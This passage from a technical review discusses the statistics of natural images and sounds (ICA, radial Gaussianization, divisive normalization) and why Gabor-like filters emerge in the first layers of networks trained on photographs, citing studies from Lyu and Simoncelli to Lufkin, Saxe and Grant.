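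Part of the circular shape at short range may arise because a band-pass signal looks locally like a wave. If its value at one point is a cos φ, with amplitude a and phase φ, its value a quarter of a cycle further on is a sin φ, up to a sign. If all phases are equally common, such pairs spread evenly around circles of radius a. The two pixels are then samples of the same wave, so we wouldn't expect them to be separate causes. Several earlier researchers had traced the spherical symmetry of local image statistics to features with arbitrary phases or angles.

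Blocks of pixels allow a stronger test because they contain more than one local wave. Lyu and Simoncelli applied ICA to square blocks 3 to 15 pixels wide and measured the kurtosis of very many random projections. They compared the results with two artificial data sets. For the first, they gave every vector a random direction but kept its length, which made the data spherical. For the second, they drew each ICA component separately from its own histogram, which made the components independent.

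For small blocks, the independent data had kurtosis values from about 5 to 16 (a Gaussian has 3), with the largest along the component axes. As the blocks grew, these values approached 3. The average kurtosis of the real blocks stayed much higher, similar to that of the spherical data. But kurtosis varied more in the real blocks than in the spherical data, so the real distribution is not perfectly spherical.

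Radial Gaussianization removed much more dependence from small blocks than ICA did, and ICA removed only slightly more than PCA. The radial method's advantage shrank as the blocks grew, as expected if larger blocks contain more pairs that are almost independent. A single contrast value describes a small neighbourhood well but a whole image poorly.

### The same pattern in sound

Lyu and Simoncelli (2009) ran a similar test on ten sound clips in *Reducing statistical dependencies in natural signals using radial Gaussianization*, a conference paper on the method. The clips lasted 15 to 20 seconds and included animal vocalizations and recordings from natural environments. They used a gammatone filter to select frequencies around 3,078 Hz, then compared pairs of samples from its output.

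Whitening removed roughly 20% of the multi-information at short separations, and ICA removed very little more. At separations from about 0.2 to 2 milliseconds, ICA gave a modest improvement over PCA. Radial Gaussianization removed nearly all of the multi-information for samples less than 0.5 milliseconds apart. Samples more than 2.5 milliseconds apart were almost independent to begin with, and radial Gaussianization made them more dependent.

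The objection about waves applies more strongly here. At 3,078 Hz a cycle lasts about 0.32 milliseconds, so the pairs with almost complete removal are at most one and a half cycles apart. The experiment establishes that neighbouring samples of a filtered sound share an amplitude. It is weaker evidence that separate auditory filters do. The dependence that Schwartz and Simoncelli found between filters at different frequencies is better evidence for that.

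### Dividing by the neighbours

If the activity around a filter predicts the variance of its response, dividing by that prediction should remove the dependence. Schwartz and Simoncelli replaced each response L_i with

L_i² / (w_i1 L_1² + w_i2 L_2² + … + σ²)

where the sum runs over neighbouring filters. They chose the weights to fit natural images or sounds. After division, the variance of one response was roughly constant whatever the value of its neighbour.

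Physiologists already knew this operation as divisive normalization and used it to describe how the activity of surrounding neurons reduces a neuron's response. In the visual cortex, a grating around a neuron's receptive field suppresses the neuron's response more when the bars run parallel to its preferred orientation than when they run at right angles to it. The model did the same, because contours in photographs tend to continue, so parallel filters predict one another's variance best. It also reproduced suppression in an auditory nerve fibre, which was stronger when the interfering tone was close to the fibre's preferred frequency. Schwartz and Simoncelli adjusted σ to match each cell's sensitivity, but they did not fit the weights to the neurons.

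Divisive normalization resembles radial Gaussianization but removes less dependence. With equal weights, it divides every component by √(b + c|x|²), where b and c are constants. The length of the output cannot exceed 1/√c, whereas the length of a Gaussian vector has no upper limit, so the output cannot be exactly Gaussian. On 5-by-5 blocks from one photograph, Lyu and Simoncelli found that divisive normalization removed 0.17 bits of dependence per coefficient and radial Gaussianization removed 0.26.

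Such results suggest that sensory systems may correct for shared contrast, which would be unnecessary if linear filters already gave independent outputs. But neurons' limited range of firing rates could by itself explain why they turn down their responses to strong inputs.

### How much redundancy ICA removes

Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured how much ICA gains from its oriented filters. They cut colour photographs of natural scenes and greenhouse plants around Bristol into patches of 7 by 7 pixels. Each grey patch had 49 values, and each colour patch had 147. They repeated the analysis on ten pairs of training and test sets.

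Their baseline was random whitening, which removes all correlations and then applies a random rotation, rather than one chosen to find edges or other structure. They improved the usual ICA algorithm by making it optimize the same entropy estimate they later used to evaluate it, which gave ICA the best chance of outperforming the baseline.

The table gives two measures. "Extra redundancy removed" is the reduction in multi-information beyond what random whitening achieves, as a share of the total reduction from raw pixels. "Log-loss" is the average number of bits per component that a model needs to describe new patches, so lower is better.

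| Model | Extra redundancy removed, grey | Extra redundancy removed, colour | Log-loss, grey | Log-loss, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random whitening | 0 | 0 | 1.94 | 1.95 |
| Symmetric whitening | 0.82% | 1.44% | 1.90 | 1.86 |
| PCA | 1.12% | 1.52% | 1.90 | 1.87 |
| ICA | 2.39% | 3.20% | 1.85 | 1.78 |
| Spherical model | not applicable | not applicable | 1.65 | 1.67 |

Almost all the redundancy that ICA removes is correlation, which any whitening transformation would also remove. ICA's advantage stayed at about 3% even with larger patches.

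The spherical model does even better, although it ignores filter shape. It assumes that all directions in the whitened data are equally likely and describes the vector lengths with a two-parameter gamma distribution. In the 2008 preprint of the same study, Eichhorn and colleagues counted 10,440 parameters for ICA on colour patches, of which 10,296 describe the rotation and 144 describe the shapes of the separate distributions. Theis and colleagues later found that overcomplete bases also performed worse than a single elliptical distribution.

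The 2.39% figure looks small partly because it measures ICA's gain against the large reduction that comes from removing correlations. A fairer measure for ICA may be the improvement in log-loss over random whitening, which already removes correlations. By that measure, ICA achieves 31% of the spherical model's gain for grey patches and 59% for colour. ICA therefore finds some structure that whitening misses, but the improvement is smaller than that from knowing the distribution of contrast.

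Eichhorn and colleagues looked for another measure on which ICA's advantage would look large, but did not find one. Patches generated by the ICA model looked no more natural than those generated with random whitening. When the researchers rounded the components and rebuilt the image, PCA needed up to 1 bit less per component than ICA for the same squared error. ICA's axes, unlike PCA's, are not at right angles in pixel space, so the same rounding produces a larger error in the pixels.

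### Random projections and shuffled components

The formula for the kurtosis of a mixture gives a direct test of the ICA model. If every cause has an excess kurtosis of k, a mixture with weights w_i has k times the sum of the w_i^4. For a random direction in n dimensions, each w_i^4 averages 3/(n(n + 2)). The average over random projections is therefore

excess kurtosis = 3k/(n + 2)

which falls towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. Under the ICA model, a random filter should give a nearly Gaussian response.

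Real responses don't match this prediction. Eichhorn and colleagues fitted each response with a density proportional to e^(−|y/s|^α), where s sets the scale and α the shape. A Gaussian has α = 2 and a Laplace distribution has α = 1. On grey patches the average α was 0.84 for the ICA components and 1.01 for random projections, which correspond to excess kurtoses of about 4.8 and 2.9. With 48 dimensions left after removing the average brightness, the formula predicts an excess kurtosis of only 0.29 for a random projection, a tenth of the value implied by the fit.

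Bell and Sejnowski's older measurements are also inconsistent with independence. Their ICA outputs had a mean excess kurtosis of 10.04, and their PCA outputs had 3.74. If the ICA components were independent, the PCA outputs could be this kurtotic only if each PCA filter depended almost entirely on about three of the 144 components. But the PCA filters are gratings that fill the patch, and a small ICA edge filter covers only a fraction of it.

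Eichhorn and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a shuffling test that does not rely on kurtosis. They took the table of ICA responses, with one row for each component and one column for each patch, and shuffled every row separately. Each component kept the same histogram, but the values in a column no longer came from the same patch. They then rotated the shuffled components into a random basis. If the original components had been independent, shuffling would not have changed their joint distribution.

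Shuffling removed the heavy tails. Eichhorn and colleagues report in the preprint that, before shuffling, the entropy of the responses in the random basis was about 0.1 bits below that of a Gaussian, close to the 0.104 bits for a Laplace distribution. After shuffling, it was about 0.001 bits below. The heavy tails in a random direction therefore came almost entirely from ICA components being large on the same patches.

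This is very strong evidence that the components within a patch are not independent, but it doesn't show why. The cause could be differences in contrast between photographs, between places in one photograph, or between kinds of object.

### Why earlier estimates disagreed

Before this study, published estimates of ICA's advantage ranged from less than 5% to more than 100%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers measured and how they prepared the images.

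Lewicki and Olshausen reported in 1999 that their learned bases were 15 to 20% better than traditional ones. They used photographs already filtered to even out the spectrum. The filtering had removed much of the correlation, so ICA's contribution looked larger relative to the redundancy that remained.

Lee, Wachtler and Sejnowski had put ICA's advantage over decorrelation at about 20% for grey images and more than 100% for colour. Eichhorn and colleagues used the same colour data but could not reproduce the larger figure or find out which estimation procedure had produced it. In the preprint they pointed to an inconsistency in the published numbers. The reported kurtosis of the ICA components was below 20, which implies that their entropy was at most 0.52 bits below a Gaussian's. Decorrelation removes around 4 bits, so ICA could have added less than 15% to that.

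Bethge (2006), in *Factorial coding of natural images*, had already found an advantage below 5% for grey images, and had checked it on different pictures and with different kinds of preprocessing. The later study extended this to colour. Because the low estimate now rests on both kinds of image and on several measures, it is the most credible published figure.

Other researchers tried to estimate all the higher-order dependence in images, including whatever ICA cannot remove. Petrov and Zhaoping used histograms and concluded that higher-order dependence was about a fifth as large as the dependence due to correlation. Chandler and Field compared distances between patches and found that it was the larger of the two. The total is still unknown. Petrov and Zhaoping considered only pixels within a very small neighbourhood, and Chandler and Field's method becomes unreliable in many dimensions.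 Both results also change if one first takes, say, the logarithm of the pixel values.

Eichhorn and colleagues concluded that images contain significant higher-order structure and that oriented linear filters are not very effective at capturing it. A small gain from ICA therefore does not imply that there is little such structure.

### What oriented filters still contribute

ICA consistently returns oriented edge filters across different photographs and algorithms. The spherical model cannot explain this, even though it fits better. If the distribution of image patches were exactly spherical, every direction would be equally good, and ICA would return a random rotation.

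Sinz and Bethge, in *The Conjoint Effect of Divisive Normalization and Orientation Selectivity on Redundancy Reduction*, tested a family of models that allows for both shared contrast and special directions. In a spherical model, the density depends on the sum of the squares of the components. Sinz and Bethge replaced the square with a power p:

|y_1|^p + |y_2|^p + … + |y_n|^p

When p = 2, this is the spherical model. For smaller p, the surfaces of equal probability stick out along the axes (for p = 1 in two dimensions they are diamonds), so the choice of filters matters.

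One study compared three sets of filters on grey patches of 15 by 15 pixels: ICA, symmetric whitening, and a set that mixed all the ICA components with equal weights and varying signs. If the components are independent, this mixing should make the responses as Gaussian as possible. The table shows how many bits per component each set saved compared with raw pixels.

| Filters | Components treated as independent | Shared contrast included |
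|---|---|---|
| Equal mixtures of ICA components | 3.29 | 3.57 |
| Symmetric whitening | 3.36 | 3.59 |
| ICA | 3.41 | 3.62 |

ICA filters were best in both columns, but their advantage over the equal mixtures fell from 0.116 bits to 0.051 when the model included shared contrast. A contrast adjustment could therefore supply more than half of ICA's apparent gain from filter shape, whatever filters were used. The remaining 0.051 bits were about 1.4% of the total reduction.

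The remaining difference between oriented filters and symmetric whitening is small, but it was statistically significant even with shared contrast in the model. Sinz and Bethge also optimized the filters under the contrast model, starting from either the ICA solution or a random rotation. Both runs produced oriented filters that looked just like those from ICA. Learning edge filters therefore does not depend on the false assumption that their outputs are independent.

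A shared contrast does not explain all the structure in images. Simoncelli estimated that the sign of a wavelet coefficient carries only about 0.4 bits when the signs of its neighbours are known. If a shared contrast were the only link between uncorrelated coefficients, each sign would be unpredictable and carry a full bit. Lyu and Simoncelli reported a preliminary observation that ICA and sparse coding can still find oriented filters in images after local radial Gaussianization, which also suggests that the edges are separate from the contrast.

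### Sparseness after allowing for contrast

Shared contrast also makes the individual components appear sparser. Suppose, as a simplification, that each ICA component is a common contrast multiplied by an independent cause. The fits of Eichhorn and colleagues then allow a rough calculation. The random projections have a kurtosis of about 5.9, and contrast accounts for nearly all of the excess over the Gaussian value of 3, since mixing 48 independent causes gives a nearly Gaussian distribution. Dividing out the contribution of contrast leaves the causes with an excess kurtosis of about 1, compared with 4.8 for the ICA components.

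If a source is either off or Gaussian, an excess kurtosis of 4.8 would mean that it is active on 38% of patches, and a value of 1 would mean about 75%. These percentages don't measure how often edges occur, because rare activity and long tails both raise kurtosis. But they show how much of the apparent rarity of edges in small patches could come from the difference between busy and smooth regions. A network that divides out local contrast would receive considerably less sparse inputs than the published kurtosis values suggest.

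Pixels in a filtered image are nearly independent when they are more than about 32 pixels apart, as are samples of filtered sound more than 2.5 milliseconds apart. An image could therefore contain many groups of features, where features in the same group depend strongly on each other but the groups vary almost independently. If so, interference between overlapping features would depend on whether they belong to the same group.

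In *Assignment of Multiplicative Mixtures in Natural Images*, Schwartz, Sejnowski and Dayan study how to decide which filter responses share a common multiplier, which they call the assignment problem. They treat the assignment as another hidden variable to infer from the image, instead of fixing the groups in advance.

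## First-layer filters of networks trained on photographs

Sparse coding and ICA favour sparse or independent outputs by design. A network trained to name the object in a photograph is trained only to reduce classification errors, but its first layer computes dot products between filters and small image patches, as ICA does. If Gabor filters come from the structure of photographs, and not just from the design of ICA and sparse coding, the network should learn them too.

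The prediction assumes that detecting edges helps with the task. A network trained to compute the average brightness of a photograph would need only a uniform filter.

### AlexNet and InceptionV1

The classic example is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained in 2012 to classify photographs from ImageNet. It is a convolutional network, meaning that it slides each filter across the image with the same weights at every position. The first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, each with separate weights for red, green and blue. Many are localized, oriented gratings much like ICA filters, and many others are blobs of colour.

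InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014, has a similar first layer. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter article about a study by Chris Olah and colleagues, 85% of the layer's filters detect lines or contrasting colours. These filters are messier than those of other networks, possibly because the training methods of the time gave the first layer only a weak signal. Units in the second layer can be harder to classify. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to split one such unit into detectors for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges.

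ICA on grey patches cannot predict colour filters, but pairwise correlations may explain which colours these filters compare. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) compares AlexNet's filters with the principal components of 3.1 million ImageNet patches of the same size. The leading components include two colour axes, and AlexNet's colour filters mostly lie along them.

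ICA also does not predict that Gabor filters in these networks nearly always come in pairs of opposite sign. In a linear code, one filter can represent both a light-to-dark edge and a dark-to-light edge, with a positive response to one and a negative response to the other. Convolutional networks usually set negative responses to zero, so they need a second filter of opposite sign to represent the other edge.

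AlexNet's first layer moves its filters in steps of four pixels, so it computes 96 responses for every 48 new input values (4 by 4 pixels in three colours). This makes the layer about twice overcomplete. If every filter has a partner of opposite sign and we count each pair as one feature, the layer is only about complete.

Networks trained on photographs do not always learn Gabor filters. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) describes small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs only 32 pixels wide, using four learning rules, including backpropagation, the standard method. Each filter's score was the peak of its frequency spectrum divided by the spectrum's mean. The average was 1.99 after backpropagation and 1.73 for random weights, a difference of about half a standard deviation. This score is a crude measure of resemblance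 to a Gabor filter, since a grating that fills the window would score higher than a Gabor filter. The untrained network also matched human brain scans of the primary visual cortex slightly better than the backpropagation network did, so a resemblance to the visual cortex need not come from learned features.

### When the filters form

In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) trained AlexNet and two later convolutional networks, DenseNet121 and ResNet18, on ImageNet and saved the weights at 50 logarithmically spaced points during training. For each set of saved weights, they took the dot products of every first-layer filter with random ImageNet patches, scaled each filter's responses to unit variance, and averaged the excess kurtosis over all filters.

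In all three networks, the excess kurtosis started close to zero, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and then levelled off. Snapshots of AlexNet show rough Gabor shapes emerging in the same period, and the rest of training sharpened them. Each step used 128 photographs, so 10,000 steps is almost exactly one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

The starting value is low compared with the excess kurtosis of about 2.9 that Eichhorn and colleagues' measurements imply for random projections of natural patches. A likely reason is that they whitened their patches and removed the average brightness, whereas networks usually receive ordinary pixels. If two pixels in a patch have a correlation of 0.8 on average, overall brightness accounts for about 80% of the variance in a random filter's response. Pixel brightness has a limited range, so its distribution has no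 long tails.

Some of the rise in kurtosis may therefore occur because the filters stop responding to overall brightness, since their remaining responses are heavy-tailed whatever the shape of the filter. The snapshots are better evidence that Gabor filters form at this stage. A stronger test of the kurtosis result would compare the learned filters with random filters whose weights sum to zero.

### How much data the search needs

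Ricci and colleagues also studied how many samples an algorithm needs to find a non-Gaussian direction. In their model, the data have d dimensions and are Gaussian in every direction except one, which they call the spike. Along the spike, each sample is plus or minus a fixed value, with added noise. They whiten the data, so PCA cannot find the spike.

The formula for the kurtosis of a mixture shows why the search is hard. Let α be the dot product of the current filter and the spike, both of unit length. Since the spike is the only non-Gaussian direction, the excess kurtosis along the filter is α⁴ times the excess kurtosis along the spike. In d dimensions, a random filter has an α of about 1/√d. With 100 dimensions, α is about 0.1, so the excess kurtosis starts at about a ten-thousandth of its full size. An algorithm needs many samples to tell such a small value from sampling noise.

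The table gives the number of samples needed, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. FastICA is the most widely used ICA algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, uses one new sample per step here.

| Method | Samples needed | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, with unlimited computing time | d | 100 |
| Stochastic gradient descent on a suitably smoothed objective | d² | 10,000 |
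| Ordinary stochastic gradient descent | d³ | 1 million |
| FastICA | d⁴ | 100 million |

No known efficient algorithm needs fewer than about d² samples. Smoothing reaches this limit by averaging the objective over directions far from the current filter, which gives a usable signal where the objective is otherwise almost flat. This works only if the measure of non-Gaussianity suits the data. Excess kurtosis suits this model, but one of the standard alternatives does not, and with that measure smoothing does not reduce the number of samples below d³. Ricci and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot be matched to the data this way in practice.

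They then ran FastICA on ImageNet patches. It made no progress with 2d patches, but with 2d² patches it improved from the start, much sooner than the theory predicts. They ruled out skewness as the reason because FastICA's measures are symmetric and cannot detect it. Heavy tails alone did not explain the result either, since the theory remained accurate when the hidden signal had a Laplace distribution. Real patches may be more strongly non-Gaussian than the model. The ratio of the fourth moment along a Gabor filter to that along a random direction tended towards a value above 2, the ratio for a Laplace spike, but the estimates converged slowly.

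Photographs also have many heavy-tailed directions instead of one, which should make the search easier. In 100 dimensions, a random filter has an overlap of about 0.1 with any given direction, but its largest overlap with 100 perpendicular directions is typically about 0.27. The starting signal is proportional to the fourth power of the overlap, so it is about 50 times as strong as with a single direction.

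This theory helps explain how gradient descent could find Gabor filters with a realistic amount of data. It doesn't explain why training a classifier should produce them, because the objective in the theory is to maximize non-Gaussianity. Researchers have tried to isolate the cause of these filters by removing the labels, most of the photographs, or all of the photographs.

### Random labels

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) gave every image a random label and trained networks to memorize the labels. The labels had nothing to do with the images, so any regularity in the filters had to come from the images, the architecture or the training procedure.

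Maennel and colleagues proved that when the inputs are Gaussian, the labels are random and the starting weights favour no direction, the covariance matrix of the trained filters has the same principal directions as the covariance matrix of the inputs. They call this alignment. Reversing the sign of every input along one principal direction does not change the distribution of the inputs, and the labels are random, so reversing the filters' weights along that direction must not change the distribution of trained filters either. A filter's weight along that direction is therefore as likely to be positive as negative, whatever its other weights are, so weights along different principal directions are uncorrelated.

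Real images are not Gaussian, but the filters of a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 stayed close to alignment throughout training, with both random and real labels. Maennel and colleagues suggest that the result also holds for real labels because a 3 by 3 pixel patch contains almost no information about what is in the photograph.

Training on random labels also helped the networks learn a second set of labels faster. In a network with one convolutional layer, Maennel and colleagues reproduced almost all of this gain by drawing new filters from a Gaussian distribution with the learned covariance. Pairwise statistics are therefore enough to explain almost all of the gain from that layer. In a network with three convolutional layers, building each layer's filters from the covariance of that layer's inputs raised test accuracy after 100 training steps from 31% to 40%.

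None of this shows whether the filters look like Gabor functions, because very different sets of filters can have the same covariance. For example, PCA, symmetric whitening and ICA all satisfy W^T W = C^(−1). If the filters average to zero, W^T W is proportional to their covariance matrix, and C^(−1) has the same principal directions as C. All three sets of filters are therefore perfectly aligned with the patches, although they look very different. Maennel and colleagues note that the alignment is not obvious from individual filters.

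However, the sign-reversal argument suggests that pairwise correlations are not enough to produce Gabor filters. Reversing the signs of some of the gratings that make up a Gabor filter spreads the pattern across the window. If twenty gratings contribute strongly, there are about a million combinations of signs, and only a small fraction of them give a localized filter. With Gaussian inputs and random labels, all the combinations are equally likely, so something else must favour the localized ones. It could be either the higher-order statistics of photographs or the use of labels that depend on the image. In a convolutional network, it could also be the overlap between neighbouring windows, because the proof does not hold exactly when windows overlap.

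### A single photograph

For *A critical analysis of self-supervision* (2019), Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi trained AlexNet on a single image using three methods that need no human labels. BiGAN learns to generate images and tell them from real ones, RotNet learns to predict how far an image has been rotated, and DeepCluster learns to predict which group of similar images each image belongs to. The researchers made as many training examples as ImageNet has by taking crops of many sizes from the image, rotating and flipping them, and varying their colours.

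The first-layer filters closely resembled those of a network trained on labels, with Gabor-like edge detectors and blobs of colour. Asano and colleagues tested how useful each layer was by freezing it and training a linear classifier on its outputs to recognize the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

| Training | Accuracy from first layer | Accuracy from fifth layer |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6% | 14.1% |
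| Labels, all of ImageNet | 19.3% | 50.5% |
| BiGAN, all of ImageNet | 17.7% | 28.0% |
| BiGAN, one photograph | 20.4% | 16.0% |
| RotNet, all of ImageNet | 18.8% | 36.5% |
| RotNet, one photograph | 19.9% | 21.9% |
| DeepCluster, all of ImageNet | 18.0% | 30.6% |
| DeepCluster, one photograph | 20.7% | 21.0% |

One photograph was enough to train the first layer but far from enough to train the fifth. The first-layer result is less surprising given that a large photograph contains many small patches. This one had 4.9 million pixels, nearly twice as many as the ten photographs in Olshausen and Field's experiment combined.

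In a smaller experiment with a drawing as the only training image, Asano and colleagues tested which alterations mattered by measuring first-layer accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training on unaltered copies of the drawing gave 57.9%, practically the same as random weights. Rotation alone gave 61.4%, crops of varying size alone gave 67.9%, and all the alterations together gave 68.1%. Crops show the network many more patches, and because natural images have similar statistics at every scale, resizing a photograph produces further patches with roughly the same statistics.

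The experiment shows that a network can learn Gabor filters without human labels or a wide variety of scenes. It cannot separate the effects of pairwise correlations from those of higher-order statistics, because a single photograph has both. The accuracy figures also reveal little about the shapes of the filters. BiGAN learned many edge detectors and DeepCluster learned many rather redundant point detectors, yet their first layers were about equally useful.

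### Images made from noise

With artificial images, researchers can control the statistics separately. Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, trained a network based on AlexNet on 105,000 images from each of several random processes. The network learned to give similar outputs for different crops of the same image. The researchers then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its outputs to recognize 100 ImageNet categories in real photographs.

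| Training images | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 21% |
| Noise with a power spectrum like that of photographs | 31% |
| Textures with heavy-tailed wavelet coefficients | 31% |
| Noise with matching spectrum and more natural colours | 37% |
| Noise with all three properties | 40% |
| Dead leaves made of upright squares | 35% |
| Dead leaves made of circles, triangles and rectangles | 39% |
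| Output of an untrained image generator, adjusted to produce oriented structure | 43% |
| Photographs from the same 100 categories | 63% |

Networks with random weights score 42 percentage points below networks trained on real photographs. Training on noise with the right spectrum closes 10 points of that gap. Adding natural colours closes another 6, and adding heavy-tailed wavelet coefficients closes 3 more. At first sight, pairwise correlations therefore seem to contribute more than sparseness.

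But the spectrum-only images are not a clean test of pairwise correlations. Baradad and colleagues drew new spectral slopes for every image, separately for the horizontal and vertical directions. Each image has no structure beyond its spectrum, but a filter's response has higher variance on some images than on others. This gives the response heavy tails across the whole collection, just as varying contrast does. A cleaner control would use the same spectrum for every image.

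In a larger experiment with a ResNet50 network and 1.3 million images per process, dead leaves images reached only 38%, compared with 56% for the noise with all three properties and 86% for photographs. Dead leaves images have sharp edges, so sharp edges are evidently not the main thing a network needs to learn from its training images, at least for this task.

All these accuracies come from a late layer, and Baradad and colleagues' feature visualizations show units in the third and fifth convolutional layers, so the study is only indirect evidence about first-layer filters. After training on upright squares, the network's features responded only to horizontal and vertical structure. The architecture was the same in every experiment, so the range of orientations must have come from the images.

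Architecture does guarantee that a filter covers only a small part of the photograph, since the designer sets the size of the window. But it does not make the filter small within that window, which PCA filters fill completely. (Theoretical work on small networks examines how localization can arise during training.)

### Patch filters in vision transformers

Many newer vision models are transformers. The original vision transformer, described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), cuts a photograph into non-overlapping squares, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and multiplies the 768 colour values of each square by a learned matrix. Each row of this matrix is a filter that covers the whole square. *Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022) points out that recent convolutional networks use filters of only 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 pixels. A filter 3 pixels wide has room for an edge but not for a grating with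 several stripes, so among current models, transformers seem a better place to look for Gabor filters.

We cannot tell from the published pictures whether the vision transformer's filters look more like those from PCA or ICA. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* shows the leading principal components of the learned filters instead of the filters themselves, and compares them to basis functions for the fine structure of a patch. But ICA filters have the same principal directions as the patches, as we have just seen, so a picture of their principal components would also show gratings, with the finest first.

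Nordström et al. (2025), in *Quick ViTs*, used the same kind of display to compare transformers trained without labels (DINOv2) and with labels (DeiT III). The components looked qualitatively different between the two methods, including in their own modified transformers, designed to respect mirror reflections and quarter turns. The training method therefore affects the patch filters, but these pictures don't establish the shapes of individual filters either.

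The transformer architecture also gives us a reason to expect that individual filters will not look like ICA filters. AlexNet sets the negative responses of each filter to zero separately, so it matters which filters the layer has. A transformer passes the whole list of responses to later layers, which begin with a normalization step and further linear maps. If we rotated the list, mixing all the filters together, and adjusted the later weights to compensate, the network would compute almost the same function with completely different filters. Training therefore should not strongly favor a set of edge detectors over a set of mixtures of them.

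Oriented features can still appear in later layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that line detectors at different angles combine into curve detectors in a transformer called ViT, one trained with DINOv2, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. A transformer could therefore lack Gabor filters in its patch matrix and still detect edges.

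### From a filter back to an objective

Classification, image generation, rotation prediction and clustering all produce Gabor filters from photographs, as do sparse coding and ICA. So if we find these filters in the first layer of an unfamiliar network, we can't infer that its designers included a sparseness penalty or that training made the outputs independent. The filters are better evidence about the training images, which probably contained edges at many positions and orientations.

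We can't assume that the responses of these filters are independent, since even the outputs of ICA are not. InceptionV1 includes a step called local response normalization, which is similar to the divisive normalization that Schwartz and Simoncelli used to remove shared contrast. Gorton found that small errors in a software copy of this step changed the network's behaviour significantly, so the later layers depend on contrast being adjusted in a particular way.

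The mix of filters may be better evidence of the training objective than the presence of Gabor filters. Asano and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same photograph and got mostly edge detectors with one objective and many point detectors with another. But they compared the filters by eye, and a reliable inference would need filter counts from many training runs with each objective.

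## Small networks trained on data with controlled statistics

Photographs combine correlations, edges and varying contrast, so it is hard to tell which of these leads a network to learn small, localized filters. Artificial data can separate them. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained small networks on two kinds of input with the same pairwise correlations but different higher-order statistics. The networks were fully connected (every hidden unit receives every pixel), so the architecture could not make the filters small.

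### Telling long correlations from short ones

The network sorts inputs into two classes that differ in how far the correlations between pixels extend. To make an input, Ingrosso and Goldt first draw a Gaussian vector z in which the correlation between pixels i and j is

e^(−(|i − j|/ξ)²)

where |i − j| is the distance between the pixels and ξ is the correlation length. In the main experiment the images were 28 by 28 pixels, and ξ was 2.8 pixels in one class and 5.6 in the other. Every pixel then passes through a saturating function:

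x_i = erf(g z_i/√2) / Z(g)

Here erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and Z(g) scales every pixel to unit variance. When the gain g is small, the curve is nearly straight over the range of z, so x stays almost Gaussian. When g is large, most pixels are close to one of two values, and the image consists of light and dark regions with sharp edges.

These pixels have negative excess kurtosis, unlike the sources in sparse coding, which have positive excess kurtosis. At g = 1 their values are uniformly distributed, with an excess kurtosis of −1.2. As g grows, the excess kurtosis falls towards −2, the lowest value any distribution can have.

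The saturating function also changes the correlations, so Ingrosso and Goldt gave their Gaussian control data the covariance of the finished inputs x rather than that of z. The two data sets therefore differ only in their higher-order statistics.

They measured localization with the inverse participation ratio (IPR) of a filter's weights:

IPR = (w_1^4 + … + w_D^4) / (w_1² + … + w_D²)²

The IPR is 1 if only one weight is nonzero, and 1/D if all D weights have the same magnitude. With 784 pixels, a sinusoid that fills the image has an IPR of about 0.002, and a filter spread evenly over 20 pixels has 0.05.

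A network with 100 hidden units classified more than 98% of the non-Gaussian inputs correctly. About half of the units developed localized filters and detected the long correlations. The others detected the short correlations, with filters made of a few high-frequency gratings. On the Gaussian control, the units again split evenly between the two classes, but none developed localized filters. Accuracy was only slightly lower, so localized filters result more from the data than from the demands of the task.

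The localized filters had similar shapes, and their positions were spread across the whole input, much as if the network had learned to slide one filter over the image. In a one-dimensional version of the task, the filters closely resembled those of a convolutional network.

Ingrosso and Goldt kept the second layer's weights fixed in these experiments. When they trained those weights too, localized filters formed early but later developed an oscillation. Localized filters also formed with a different loss and with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which set negative responses to zero, though some units then had low- or high-frequency gratings instead.

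To find out which statistics matter, they studied a single neuron whose learning depends only on average products of two or four pixels. The part of the four-pixel average that pairwise correlations cannot explain is called the fourth-order cumulant, and it is zero for Gaussian data. With the cumulant included, the neuron's filter became more localized as the gain increased. Without it, the filter did not localize at any gain. But the cumulant has an entry for every combination of four pixels, or 100 million entries for a 100-pixel input, so this result doesn't show which property of the inputs is responsible.

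### The amplifier in a single neuron

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, traced the effect to the distribution of a single pixel. They trained a neuron that computes max(0, w·x) to output 1 for inputs with long correlations and 0 for inputs with short ones, using gradient descent on the squared error. The loss does not reward sparse or independent responses.

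They assume that pixels far apart are nearly independent, and that shifting an input does not change its probability (pixels that leave at one end re-enter at the other). They also assume that an input and its negative are equally probable. This sign symmetry makes the average output half the average magnitude of w·x, so the squared error works out as

loss = 1/2 − (1/2) × (average of |w·x| over long-correlation inputs) + (1/4) w·(Σ_0 + Σ_1)w

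where Σ_0 and Σ_1 are the covariance matrices of the short-correlation and long-correlation classes. The last term depends only on pairwise correlations. Higher-order statistics therefore affect learning only through the average magnitude of the response.

For the early part of training, and for inputs with many pixels, Lufkin and colleagues derive

(2/τ) dw/dt = φ(a) − (Σ_0 + Σ_1)w, where a = Σ_1 w / √(w·Σ_1 w)

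Here τ is the learning rate, and φ acts separately on each entry of a. If the pixels have unit variance, a_i is the correlation between pixel i and the neuron's response across the long-correlation inputs. Multiplying by Σ_1 replaces each weight with a weighted sum of the weights around it, so a_i is large where neighbouring weights are large and have the same sign.

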